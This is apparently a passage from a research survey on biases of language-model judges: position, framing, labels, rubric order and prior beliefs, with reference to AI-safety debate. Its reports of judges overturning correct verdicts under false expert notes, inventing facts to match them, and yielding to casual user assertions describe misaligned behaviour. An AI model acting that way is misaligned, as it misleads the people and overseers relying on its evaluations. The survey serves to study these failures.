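Researchers know little about why a particular judge leans one way. They do have some candidate mechanisms in the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes each token by drawing on other tokens in the prompt, with a weight for each called attention. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) lists three features of this process that treat positions unequally:

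- A token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model can process the second argument in the light of the first, but not the first in the light of the second.
- Models give the opening tokens of a prompt a lot of attention whatever they contain.
- The usual ways of encoding the distance between tokens weaken the link between tokens that are far apart, which favours recent text.

These features pull in opposite directions. *Order Matters* (2026), which tested judges of image sequences, attributes a pull towards the start to the one-way flow of information and a pull towards the end to the encoding of distance. It adds that later training amplifies the competition between them. Its judges leaned towards the start when they looked for an image that didn't belong and towards the end when they looked for images in the wrong order. The paper says the theory predicts this, but a theory with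 one force for each direction can fit almost any result, and it doesn't predict the offset of a new judge on a new task.

The verdict may also change because the model tends to answer with a particular letter. Most tests label the first argument A and the second B, so a preference for B looks the same as a preference for whichever argument comes second.

### Who gets the last word

So far the two texts have stayed the same whichever came first. In a debate, the second speaker can read the first speaker's argument and answer it, so changing the order also changes the texts. The second speaker may win because the judge favours whichever argument comes second or because nobody replied to the final point.

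In *Debatrix*, a paper on an early system for judging debates, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 transcripts of 22 competitive debates, each with four teams, and asked it three times per debate which team was best. All 66 answers named one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, and 56 named the team that spoke last. In reality, the two teams that spoke in the first half won more often. GPT-4 was right 35% of the time. A random guess would have been right 43% of the time, because 16 of the debates were knockout rounds with two winners and the researchers accepted either one.

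Liang and colleagues suggest that the last team seemed more convincing because it could refute the others and none of them could refute it. That's plausible, but the last team's speeches also came at the end of a prompt of about 15,000 tokens, and a bias towards recent text would produce the same result. Their system had the weaker ChatGPT analyse the debate speech by speech and decide from its notes. The system spread its choices over all four teams and was right 52% of the time.

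The additive model can separate the two effects if it includes a third number, *r*, for the advantage of an unanswered reply:

log-odds that the first speaker wins = *q* + *b* − *r*

Repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed measures only *b* − *r*. To measure *b* alone, the debaters have to write their arguments without seeing each other's, and the judge has to read them in both orders. If *b* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, the second speaker has a net advantage of 0.3. An experimenter who saw only the full debates would conclude that the judge leans slightly towards the second slot, when it actually leans towards the first. Even this design is approximate, because the debaters write different texts when they change places, and the offset may not be the same in both formats.

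Newer studies supply parts of this comparison. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), both sides wrote at the same time and the judges saw each debate in both orders. These are the results, under one of the study's prompts, for judges that mostly had the right answer before the debate:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct argument first | Correct argument second | Average of both orders |
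|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% | 74.1% |
| Llama | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemma | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% | 62.1% |

Averaged over both orders, debate made all three judges worse, though it appeared to help them when the correct argument always came first. If every question had the same quality gap, Gemma's figures would imply a gap of about 1.0 and an offset of about 1.9, so swapping the order would change which argument it favoured on a typical question. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect, and its accuracy was about 91%.

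The debaters could not reply to each other in these debates, so the lean towards the first argument comes only from its position. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of debates in turns, which found a bias towards the second speaker. The second speaker may benefit from making a reply that goes unanswered, though the two studies also used different judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about Covid and the climate, found that whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's accuracy more than that of Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) notes that presentation order affects people's choices too.

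Speaking last seems to give little advantage with some recent judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared full debates with debates that stopped after the opening statements. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, which included recent Claude and Gemini models, the judge reached the same verdict in both versions 94–99% of the time. The whole benefit of debate came from the critic's opening message, and the later rebuttals didn't change it. This is some evidence that *r* is small for these judges, but both sides could rebut, so the study didn't measure the advantage of speaking last.

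Speaking first has a separate advantage when the speakers influence each other. *When Order Matters* (2026) had one strong and two weak models discuss a question in turn and took the majority answer. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. No judge was involved. The early speaker changed what the others wrote, and reordering the finished transcript could not undo that.

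An argument tree has both kinds of order. An argument for a statement and an argument against it can be independent texts, so their slots are the only order that matters when the judge compares them. But the arguments at the bottom of the tree always go unanswered, and swapping slots doesn't change that. In the Great Wall tree, the remark that astronauts see roads across deserts has the last word only because the tree stops there. Another level could have included the reply that the wall is still far too thin to see from the Moon.

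### What judging both orders achieves

The usual remedy for a slot effect is to ask the judge twice, once in each order. How well this works depends on how the two results are combined.

The cleanest way to combine the two verdicts is to average their log-odds. The log-odds in favour of the width argument are *q* + *b* when it comes first and *q* − *b* when it comes second, so they average to exactly *q*, whatever the offset *b*. In the example, 0.8 and −0.2 average to 0.3, which gives the width argument 57%, the same as a judge with no lean would give it.

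Averaging the probabilities instead gives (69% + 45%) ÷ 2, which is also 57% after rounding. The difference is tiny here but grows with the offset. The average always falls on the right side of 50%, but it understates how strongly the judge prefers the better argument. According to *OSCAR*, averaging multiplies the quality gap between close pairs by about 1 − *D*², where *D* is the probability of picking the first of two equally good texts minus the probability of picking the second. A judge that picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8, so only 36% of the gap remains. On one of the paper's datasets, averaging reduced Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity to quality to 54% of what it was when the statistical model included an offset. This loss matters for a tree that uses the strength of a verdict as well as the winner.

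Many systems have access only to the verdicts. They accept a winner if it wins in both orders and otherwise declare a tie. Voting this way removes the unfairness but leaves close contests undecided. If a judge always gives its more probable answer, the result is a tie whenever |*q*| is smaller than |*b*|. The width argument wins in one order and loses in the other, so it ties despite its lead of 0.3.

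If the judge samples its answers independently, keeping only the verdicts that are the same in both orders removes the offset *b*. The odds that the width argument wins both times rather than loses both times are the product of its odds in the two orders, so the log-odds are (*q* + *b*) + (*q* − *b*) = 2*q*. In the example, the judge gives the same verdict in both orders 48% of the time, and 65% of those verdicts favor the width argument.

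Ties can discard a lot of information. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B judge pairs from RewardBench in both orders, with ties allowed and worth half a point. Combining the two verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%, while combining the probabilities first and then taking the most probable answer gave 73.1%. The two methods can differ only where the verdicts disagree, so the probabilities usually favored the right answer on pairs that became ties when the verdicts were combined.

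Llama wrote a brief explanation before each of these verdicts, and its probabilities still reflected some doubt. GPT-4o's probabilities reflected almost none after an explanation. When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked both models to explain before choosing on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of the verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.215 for Llama and 0.002 for GPT-4o. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's was 0.065. With explanations, combining GPT-4o's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised its accuracy only from 88.4% to 88.6%. If a judge's explanation already determines its verdict, measuring its real uncertainty would take several runs in each order, with a new explanation each time.

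One can also estimate the offset without swapping every pair. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, with the first-named text in the first slot each time. The three quality gaps sum to zero, because each text's score is added once and subtracted once. The three log-odds therefore add up to 3*b. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. It relies on each text having the same quality score in every comparison, which may not be true of arguments.

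### When swapping fails

Averaging the two orders cancels the offset only if the offset doesn't depend on which of the two arguments comes first. The offset can differ from pair to pair, as it apparently does from task to task, and still cancel.

Suppose a judge gives a long text a bonus of 1.0 in log-odds for coming first and a short text a bonus of 0.2. The width argument is short, the length argument is long, and the width argument is better by 0.3. With the width argument first, the log-odds in its favour are 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With the length argument first, they are 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7. The average is −0.1, so the length argument wins even though it is worse. In general, averaging the two orders leaves an error of half the difference between the two bonuses.

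Swapping the order also can't isolate a preference for long texts that applies in both slots, because that preference is already part of *q*. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that swapping identifies the position offset, but that no amount of comparison data can separate a bias tied to an item's content from the item's quality. When a statistical method is meant to correct such a bias, the size of the correction comes from the method's assumptions.

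Swapping also makes no sense when the debaters reply to each other, since a reply can't come before the argument it answers. They would have to repeat the debate in the other order. Even for independent arguments, judging both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge.

### Order inside a scoring rubric

When a judge scores each argument on its own, there is no order of arguments to affect the score, but the prompt often includes a rubric, a list that describes what deserves a 1, a 2 and so on. The judge has to pick an entry from this list, so the order of the entries could affect the score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, where six open models scored 2,816 items from four datasets, with ten orderings of a five-point rubric. Across the orderings, each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that ignored the order would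 pick each position 20% of the time.

On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Neither changing the temperature nor adding more reasoning removed the bias, and telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Showing it two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

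The order of the criteria can also affect the scores. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points out of 5. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests.

These shifts can change which text scores highest. Xu and colleagues compared scores averaged over the ten orderings with scores from ten runs of the standard order. The highest-scoring of four candidate texts changed on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Near-ties, rather than a consistent bias, probably explain some of these changes, because GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still changed its top choice on 21–38% of prompts.

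An argument's intrinsic strength in a tree is a score of this kind. Xu and colleagues didn't test a scale from 0 to 1 without descriptions, or any of the strongest closed models, so the size of the effect in those cases is unknown. When the prompt contains a rubric, shuffling it between runs is a precaution that takes little compute. Three orderings gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with human scores that ten orderings did, while ten runs of the same order gave 8%.

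## How do wording, labels and context change the verdict?

Besides the two arguments, a judge's prompt contains an instruction, names for the two sides and sometimes other text, such as an earlier conversation or someone's opinion of the case. If any of this changes the verdict without bearing on which argument is better, the result is a framing effect.

Judging both orders doesn't remove a framing effect that applies to only one side. If the prompt gives the width argument an unflattering label that lowers the log-odds in its favour by 0.5 in either slot, the average over the two orders also falls by 0.5. If the width argument is better, with a quality gap of 0.3, the average becomes −0.2 and the judge picks it only 45% of the time.

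### The instruction

Developers usually use one instruction for every comparison, so they never see whether another wording would change the verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* includes a small test of two instructions meant to be equivalent. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times under each instruction. The majority choice differed between the instructions in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

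With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 5 in 20 is about 11% to 47%, and the uncertainty is probably larger because both judges saw the same ten questions. One or two of the five changes may also be noise. In the paper's main experiment, the majority of 20 runs differed from the majority of 50 about 3% of the time, so two batches of 20 would sometimes disagree even under the same instruction. The second instruction also added step-by-step directions, which may have changed how the judges worked. The pairs were close by design, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which made changes more likely.

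Asking for the loser of a debate instead of the winner made GPT-3.5 much less accurate but had little effect on GPT-4. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had both models judge 1,500 debates from the website debate.org, using audience votes as the answer key. Each debate had one winner and one loser, so the two questions are equivalent. GPT-3.5 was right 82% of the time when asked for the winner but only 38% of the time when asked for the loser, while GPT-4 fell from 84% to 81%. If GPT-3.5 had always kept naming the winner, it would have scored 18% on the second question, so it probably did this on many debates but not all.

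Wording can change the answers to simple arithmetic too. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 word problems about two people doing something measurable, such as spending money. Six models had to decide whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Each problem came in 14 versions. Two were neutral, and the other 12 used "more", "less" or "equal" in a question or a passing remark, at the start or the end of the prompt. The researchers measured how often each model erred in a particular direction:

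directional error towards "more" = wrong answers of "more" ÷ problems whose answer is not "more"

This rate ranged from 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93% for a small Qwen model when the prompt began with neutral wording and the models gave one-word answers. Adding one of the three words usually shifted errors towards that word. The effect was strongest for "equal". Models rarely chose it wrongly under neutral wording, but did so in up to 94% of possible cases when the prompt contained it.

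Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an exception to the paper's main claim. The wording affected its answers, but did not always shift them toward the word used. Its wrong answers of "more" fell from 26% to 20% when the opening question contained "more", and rose to 51% when an opening remark contained "less".

Letting the models reason freely first brought most of the error rates below 30%. The reduction was less reliable when they had to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed data format. Shafiei and colleagues read these responses and found that the models had often done the sum correctly but then described the result from the other person's side. If the second person spent more, a model might write that the first person spent less, and the program would record "less". A judge asked which argument is weaker could likewise reach the right conclusion but give the wrong letter.

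### What the two sides are called

Liu and colleagues tested whether the labels a prompt gives the two sides affect the verdict. They used about 1,300 debates in which each side won half the time and spoke first half the time, swapped the labels between the sides, and counted how many verdicts changed. They also shuffled the order of the two possible answers in the prompt, because both judges favoured the answer listed second.

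| Judge | Labels | Verdicts that followed one label | Verdicts that followed the other | Share of verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | A and B | 178 followed B | 59 followed A | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 and −1 | 556 followed −1 | 33 followed 1 | 45% |
| GPT-4 | A and B | 36 followed B | 4 followed A | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 1 and −1 | 166 followed −1 | 11 followed 1 | 14% |

Random variation would send about as many verdicts one way as the other, so it can't explain a split of 556 to 33. GPT-3.5 showed little preference between M and N, which are also neighbouring letters, so the researchers suspect that the bias comes from how people normally use A and B rather than from alphabetical order.

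On the 1,500 debates, GPT-4 was right 86% of the time with the labels 1 and −1, but only 80% with Pro and Con, the most natural labels. Swapping Pro and Con between the sides changed almost half of GPT-4's verdicts, but this result is hard to interpret because the speeches reveal which side is which. GPT-4 may have named the winner by its real position instead of its assigned label.

Even with neutral labels, a judge might favour the side arguing for the proposition. Liu and colleagues shuffled both the labels and the order of the options, and found that GPT-3.5 still leaned towards Pro, while GPT-4 leaned towards Con. In a small pilot, asking GPT-3.5 to write an evaluation before its verdict increased its lean towards Pro. In an argument tree, a lean towards Pro would help the root claim in every contest directly below it.

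These are old models, and a later system seemed less sensitive. *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) used GPT-4o to debate whether news items were real or fake. Five judges each considered one criterion, such as factuality or clarity, and split seven points between the sides, so the 35 points could not end in a tie. In a test on 100 fake and 100 real items, reversing the speaking order changed 12 of the 200 verdicts, and renaming the sides from Affirmative and Negative to Supporter and Skeptic changed 9. In all these cases the score moved by five points or less, so the debates were close.

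Han and colleagues conclude that their system is robust to both changes. The low totals support that, but they don't measure how much the names matter. The debaters wrote new speeches each time, with some randomness, and the paper doesn't report how many verdicts change when a debate is rerun unchanged. If that number is also around nine, the names may have no effect. The new names aren't neutral either, since "Skeptic" might suggest a careful thinker. The researchers also didn't swap the names between the sides, the test that exposed GPT-3.5's preference for −1.

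### When the argument comes from a user

A model can receive a counterargument as a user's reply to its answer, or it can be shown the answer and the counterargument side by side and asked to choose. Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared these situations in *Challenging the Evaluator*, using the same counterarguments in both. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and collected cases where another model had reasoned to a different answer. The first model's answer was right in about half of these cases, and the counterargument was right in the rest.

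Seven of the eight models accepted the counterargument more often when it came from a user, and the difference was statistically significant for five. GPT-4o-mini accepted it less often. In the table, net correction is the percentage of wrong answers the model corrected minus the percentage of right answers it abandoned.

| Model | Accepted from a user | Accepted side by side | Net correction, from a user | Net correction, side by side |
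|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 11.3 | 26.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 22.4 | 35.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 31.0 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| Average of all eight | 56.1% | 43.6% | 21.1 | 24.6 |

Kim and Khashabi describe side-by-side judging as the most reliable method for correcting errors, but its average advantage comes entirely from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. The other six models did about equally well with or without it. When a model gives in more readily, it abandons more right answers but also corrects more wrong ones, and this test had about as many right answers as wrong ones. In ordinary use, where a good model is right much more often than it is wrong, giving in would do more harm.

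Tone mattered even more than the setting. When a message formally asked the models to assess a different answer, given without reasoning, they switched to it 24% of the time. When a user casually asserted the answer, also without reasoning, they switched 85% of the time and abandoned 76% of their correct answers. A full argument in the formal style made them switch only 56% of the time. Some models may have accepted the casual assertion as a correction instead of evaluating it, which would be reasonable for an assistant but is bad for a judge.

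If the judge has already endorsed one argument and then receives the other as an objection from the user, its verdict may partly depend on how easily user pushback changes its answers. The designer of an argument tree can avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for each contest and presenting both arguments as texts by third parties.

### Someone else's verdict in the prompt

The prompt may also contain an opinion about the case, such as a reviewer's note or an earlier judge's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mistaken opinion sways judges that can check the facts for themselves. The four judges could run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web, depending on the task. Each judge had to decide whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software, had completed its assignment. The roughly 980 assignments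 came from five datasets and included database changes, file sorting, web research and software repairs.

Each judge first assessed every assignment three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then ran it three more times with a note in which a supposed expert confidently asserted the opposite. The note contained no evidence, and it was false whenever the judge had originally been right. The answer key came from separate automatic checks, such as software tests. Counts in the paper's appendix give these results:

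| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% (287 of 747) | 65% (150 of 232) | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% (196 of 691) | 42% (120 of 289) | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% (169 of 707) | 46% (126 of 273) | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% (78 of 731) | 33% (81 of 247) | 75.1% |

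The paper's headline figure is that a false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. That is roughly the result for Opus, the most accurate judge without the note. Results for single datasets varied much more, from 10 of 393 correct verdicts overturned for Sonnet on software repairs to 36 of 47 for Qwen on database tasks. Sonnet had done the repairs itself, which may have made its verdicts on them harder to change.

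Some verdicts would have changed without any note, because the judges' answers varied from run to run and a correct two-to-one majority can easily reverse when the runs are repeated. With a much weaker note, whose author admitted to having only skimmed the work, 8% of correct verdicts changed, compared with 26% with the expert's note. Part of the 8% is probably noise, but noise can't account for the difference between the two notes.

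In a separate test, Brown and colleagues varied the note to find out which parts of it mattered. Sonnet first checked failed assignments against a list of possible errors. The researchers then showed it a note and measured what share of the unmarked errors it added. Sonnet added 46–65% of them when told they were present, and 22–24% when asked to check for them. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. When the claim was attributed to a human expert, Sonnet added 80% of the errors, compared with 38% when it was attributed to another language model. A tree that shows one judge's verdict to the next could therefore spread the first judge's mistakes, though less than if it attributed the verdict to a human expert.

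On four of the five datasets, a note falsely claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than one falsely claiming success. In web research, false claims of failure overturned 53% and false claims of success 14%. Software repairs were the exception, with 21% overturned by false claims of failure and 36% by false claims of success. The researchers suggest that judges may have been harder to convince that good repairs had failed because those repairs had passed tests.

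### Why checking the facts did not always help

When the note was wrong, the two Claude judges were somewhat more likely to make a harmful change in runs with more steps, even though they had more chances to discover the error. The correlations were 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. For GPT-OSS and Qwen, longer runs went with fewer harmful changes, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.12.

The Claude judges sometimes reached bad verdicts after long investigations, but these correlations don't show that investigating made the judges worse. The study didn't control how long a judge worked, and difficult cases may both take more steps and leave more room for doubt. A judge may also keep looking because its evidence contradicts the note.

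Brown and colleagues compared the runs with and without the note and sorted the harmful changes into three kinds:

- **Over-trust.** The judge finds the right answer and then defers to the note. In one case it confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, but still failed the work because the expert had.
- **Hallucination.** The judge invents a fact or a requirement to justify the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted every file correctly, then decided that the agent must have worked in the wrong folder.
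- **Under-investigation.** The judge stops before making the decisive check. In one case, an agent had analysed 12 made-up employees instead of a database of about 300,000. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and noticed. With a note praising the work, it stopped after 11 tool calls instead of 30 and gave the work 95 out of 100.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's, while the other two judges' failures were more evenly spread. A panel of three language models made these classifications, so the exact shares are uncertain. Three people independently classified 97 of the changes and attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The panel agreed with the human majority on 74% of the 97, but it classified 26 as hallucination, compared with 9 for the people. Both the panel and the people found that over-trust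 was the most common failure. Better tools would do little to fix it, because the judge already has the evidence it needs.

### When should a judge heed the context?

An expert's opinion may contain information about which argument is right, unlike an arbitrary label such as the letter B. One test of whether a cue is informative is whether it still correlates with the truth after the judge has accounted for everything else it knows. If a program assigns the labels A and B at random, they are unrelated to the truth, and any influence they have on the verdict is a framing effect. The opinion of a reviewer who is usually right is evidence, even if the reviewer gives no reasons.

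The strength of that evidence depends on the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose a reviewer is right with probability *r*, whether the work is good or bad, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judge's. The reviewer's opinion should then move the judge's log-odds by ln(*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)). That is 0 for a reviewer who guesses and about 2.2 for one who is right 90% of the time.

In the database example, the judge was 99% confident of success without the note and 70% confident of failure with it. Its odds went from 99:1 in favour of success to 7:3 against, a change by a factor of 231. If those confidence figures are accurate probabilities, the expert would have to be right about 99.6% of the time to justify the change. An expert who was right 90% of the time should have left the judge about 92% confident of success.

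The notes in the experiment were far less reliable than that. They always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so they were right only on the 24–30% of assignments where the judge had been wrong. The judges had no way to know this, and some deference to an apparent expert was reasonable on doubtful cases, but much less so after the judge had checked all 200 records. Sonnet responded to the credibility of the source, but a note with no source still led it to add 62% of the unmarked errors.

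Telling the judge to ignore all outside opinions would throw away some useful ones. In a test with Sonnet, a one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the share of Sonnet's correct verdicts that were overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that were corrected from 30% to 12%. The warning still helped overall because Sonnet's correct verdicts outnumbered its wrong ones by about three to one. Per 100 assignments, it would preserve roughly 10 correct verdicts and lose 4 or 5 corrections. It would be less beneficial if the earlier verdicts were usually right. Brown and colleagues argue that judges should learn to weigh such opinions against their own evidence, and that only about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation.

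How well a label correlates with the truth can also depend on the dataset. In the debate.org collection, the Con side won 55–63% of debates, depending on their length. A judge that leaned towards Con would gain accuracy there without understanding the arguments any better, and might lose accuracy on another set of claims. If a change in wording leaves the meaning the same, logic requires the judgment to stay the same, whatever the correlations in the data. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) applied this standard to moral dilemmas and found that agreement between pairs of models fell from 73% to 59% when "should" became "should not".

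An astronomer's statement that the Great Wall is invisible from the Moon is good evidence against the root claim, but it doesn't make a bad argument against that claim any better. If the statement appears in the prompt for every contest, it can influence every verdict, and one opinion will count as many independent reasons. It would be safer to include the statement once, as an attacker of the root claim with its own supporters and attackers.

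## Does the judge reward the sounder argument or the more persuasive one?

A judge asked to pick the "stronger" of two arguments could choose the one that would convince more readers, the one that gives better reasons, or the one for the side it thinks is right. These standards usually lead to the same choice, so a verdict rarely reveals which standard the judge applied.

### Persuasiveness, support and truth

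An argument is persuasive if it tends to convince its readers. It supports a statement if its premises are true and make the statement more probable. Truth is a property of the statement itself, so a statement can be true even when an argument for it is bad.

In the Great Wall example, a padded argument about the wall's length may well convince more readers than one dry sentence about its width, but the width argument gives the better reason, and its side is right. If that side instead argued that the wall is invisible from the Moon because it is made of stone, its argument would give no support, since many stone things are visible from far away. Length does bear on visibility, so a judge asked which argument better supports its conclusion should now pick the length argument, while a judge asked which side is right should still pick the side that says the wall is invisible.

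The claim-checking system of Wadhwa and colleagues prompts a model to say which argument is stronger with regard to the statement's truth. The model could reasonably read that as asking which argument is better or which side is true. If it picks the side it already believes, the arguments contribute nothing, and the system gives the right answer at the root only when that belief is correct.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related tension for models used as legal decision tools, which should be open to compelling arguments without being too impressionable. Hard legal questions have no answer key, so accuracy can't show whether a model is suitably open or too impressionable.

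### A judge that votes for what it already believes

A judge model has often read about a claim during training. Suppose its initial opinion is right on a share *a* of claims. It keeps that opinion on a share *k* of them, regardless of the arguments, and on the rest it decides by the arguments and is right with probability *s*. If *k* is the same for right and wrong opinions, then

accuracy = *k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *s*

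With *a* = 85%, *k* = 90% and *s* = 50%, the judge's accuracy is 81.5%, which looks decent even though the judge does no better than chance when the arguments decide its verdict. It would score 85% without reading them. On claims where its initial opinion is right only half the time, the same judge scores 50%. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o judged answers about as accurately as it solved the same problems, as one would expect from a judge that mostly compares answers with its own.

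The simplest control is to ask the judge for its opinion before it sees the arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used this control on 100 questions about little-known technologies, which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated. In a second condition, the researchers added a false general belief about the topic to the judge's instructions.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after | Correct before, false belief planted | Correct after, false belief planted |
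|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 13.1% | 8.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was right 78.9% of the time after the debate, which was less often than before it. Of the five closed models tested without planted beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount. With a false belief planted, debate pushed GPT-5.2 and Claude further towards the false side, and even Gemini stayed wrong on about 80% of questions. The models may have kept the false belief partly because their instructions told them to hold it. A belief learned in training might be easier or harder to change.

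People did better in the same study. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single adviser arguing for one answer didn't help. But because they started below 50%, they could have reached 50% by doubting their initial opinions and guessing, without understanding the debate. With roughly 100 people in each condition, 57.6% isn't clearly above 50%.

An easy way to test a single contest in an argument tree is to replace the width argument with the one about stone and ask the judge again. If the judge still picks the attacker, the width argument wasn't necessary for its verdict.

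### Rankings compared with a formula

Another approach tests whether a model ranks arguments as a formal theory of argument would, regardless of whether the claim is true. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) uses QuAD, a formal semantics that computes a strength score for each argument from the arguments for and against it. A strong opposing argument lowers the score more than a weak one does.

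The test material was 19 debates from the website DebatePedia, with 13 arguments each on average, and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, ranked the arguments in each debate from a numbered list that didn't show which argument answered which. The table gives the average rank correlation between the models' rankings and the formula's, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

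| Prompt | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Three solved examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with three solved examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The models did worse on longer debates. With the best prompt, the correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments and 0.33 for the one with 39. Shuffling the arguments without changing how they related to each other also lowered Llama's correlation under the best prompt, from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The models apparently used the original order of the conversation to work out who was answering whom.

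Sanayei and colleagues also report length and position biases. Under the plain instruction, the correlation was 0.42 among the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.11 among the second-longest quarter. When arguments were grouped by position, it ranged from −0.04 to 0.31. With the best prompt, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.69 in all four length groups, but it still ranged from 0.41 to 0.72 across the position groups. These figures measure how well models agreed with the formula in each group, not whether they preferred short or early arguments, which is what "bias" has meant for the pairwise judges. The correlations are also noisy, because a quarter of a typical debate is only three or four arguments.

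High agreement would show that a model can reconstruct a debate from plain text and take the replies into account, but not that it recognises a sound argument. The datasets had no intrinsic strengths, so every argument started at 0.5, and an argument with no replies stays at 0.5 whatever its content. An argument with one unanswered attacker and no supporters falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

In the Great Wall tree, the length and width arguments each have one reply against them, so both score 0.25, and both replies score 0.5. A model whose rankings matched the formula exactly would rank the length and width arguments equally, and the remark about desert roads above both. The formula can separate good arguments from bad ones only if it starts with sensible scores, which in an argument tree come from the judge.

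Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, since a model may have ranked an argument highly because it was good.

### Why an opponent might help the truth

Irving and others, who proposed debate in 2018, assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If that is right, making both sides more persuasive should help the judge find the truth, because the honest side gains more from the extra skill.

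*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo that had read the story argued for three rounds, one for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. The judge hadn't read the story, which largely rules out prior belief as an explanation for its verdicts, and judges without help were indeed close to guessing.

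| What the judge had | Judge model correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 32 versions of an argument and, without using an answer key, kept the one that another model predicted the judge would like most. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But when a single adviser argued without an opponent, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

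This took some care. Khan and colleagues found four biases in their judge models:

- The judges favoured longer arguments, even worse ones. The researchers rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words.
- The judges favoured certain positions. Every debate went to the judge in both orders.
- The judges sometimes believed quotations that a program had marked as unverified, although the prompt told them not to. The researchers revised the prompt to reduce this.
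- The judges were overconfident. GPT-4 Turbo was sometimes more than 98% sure of a verdict that it reversed when the answers swapped places.

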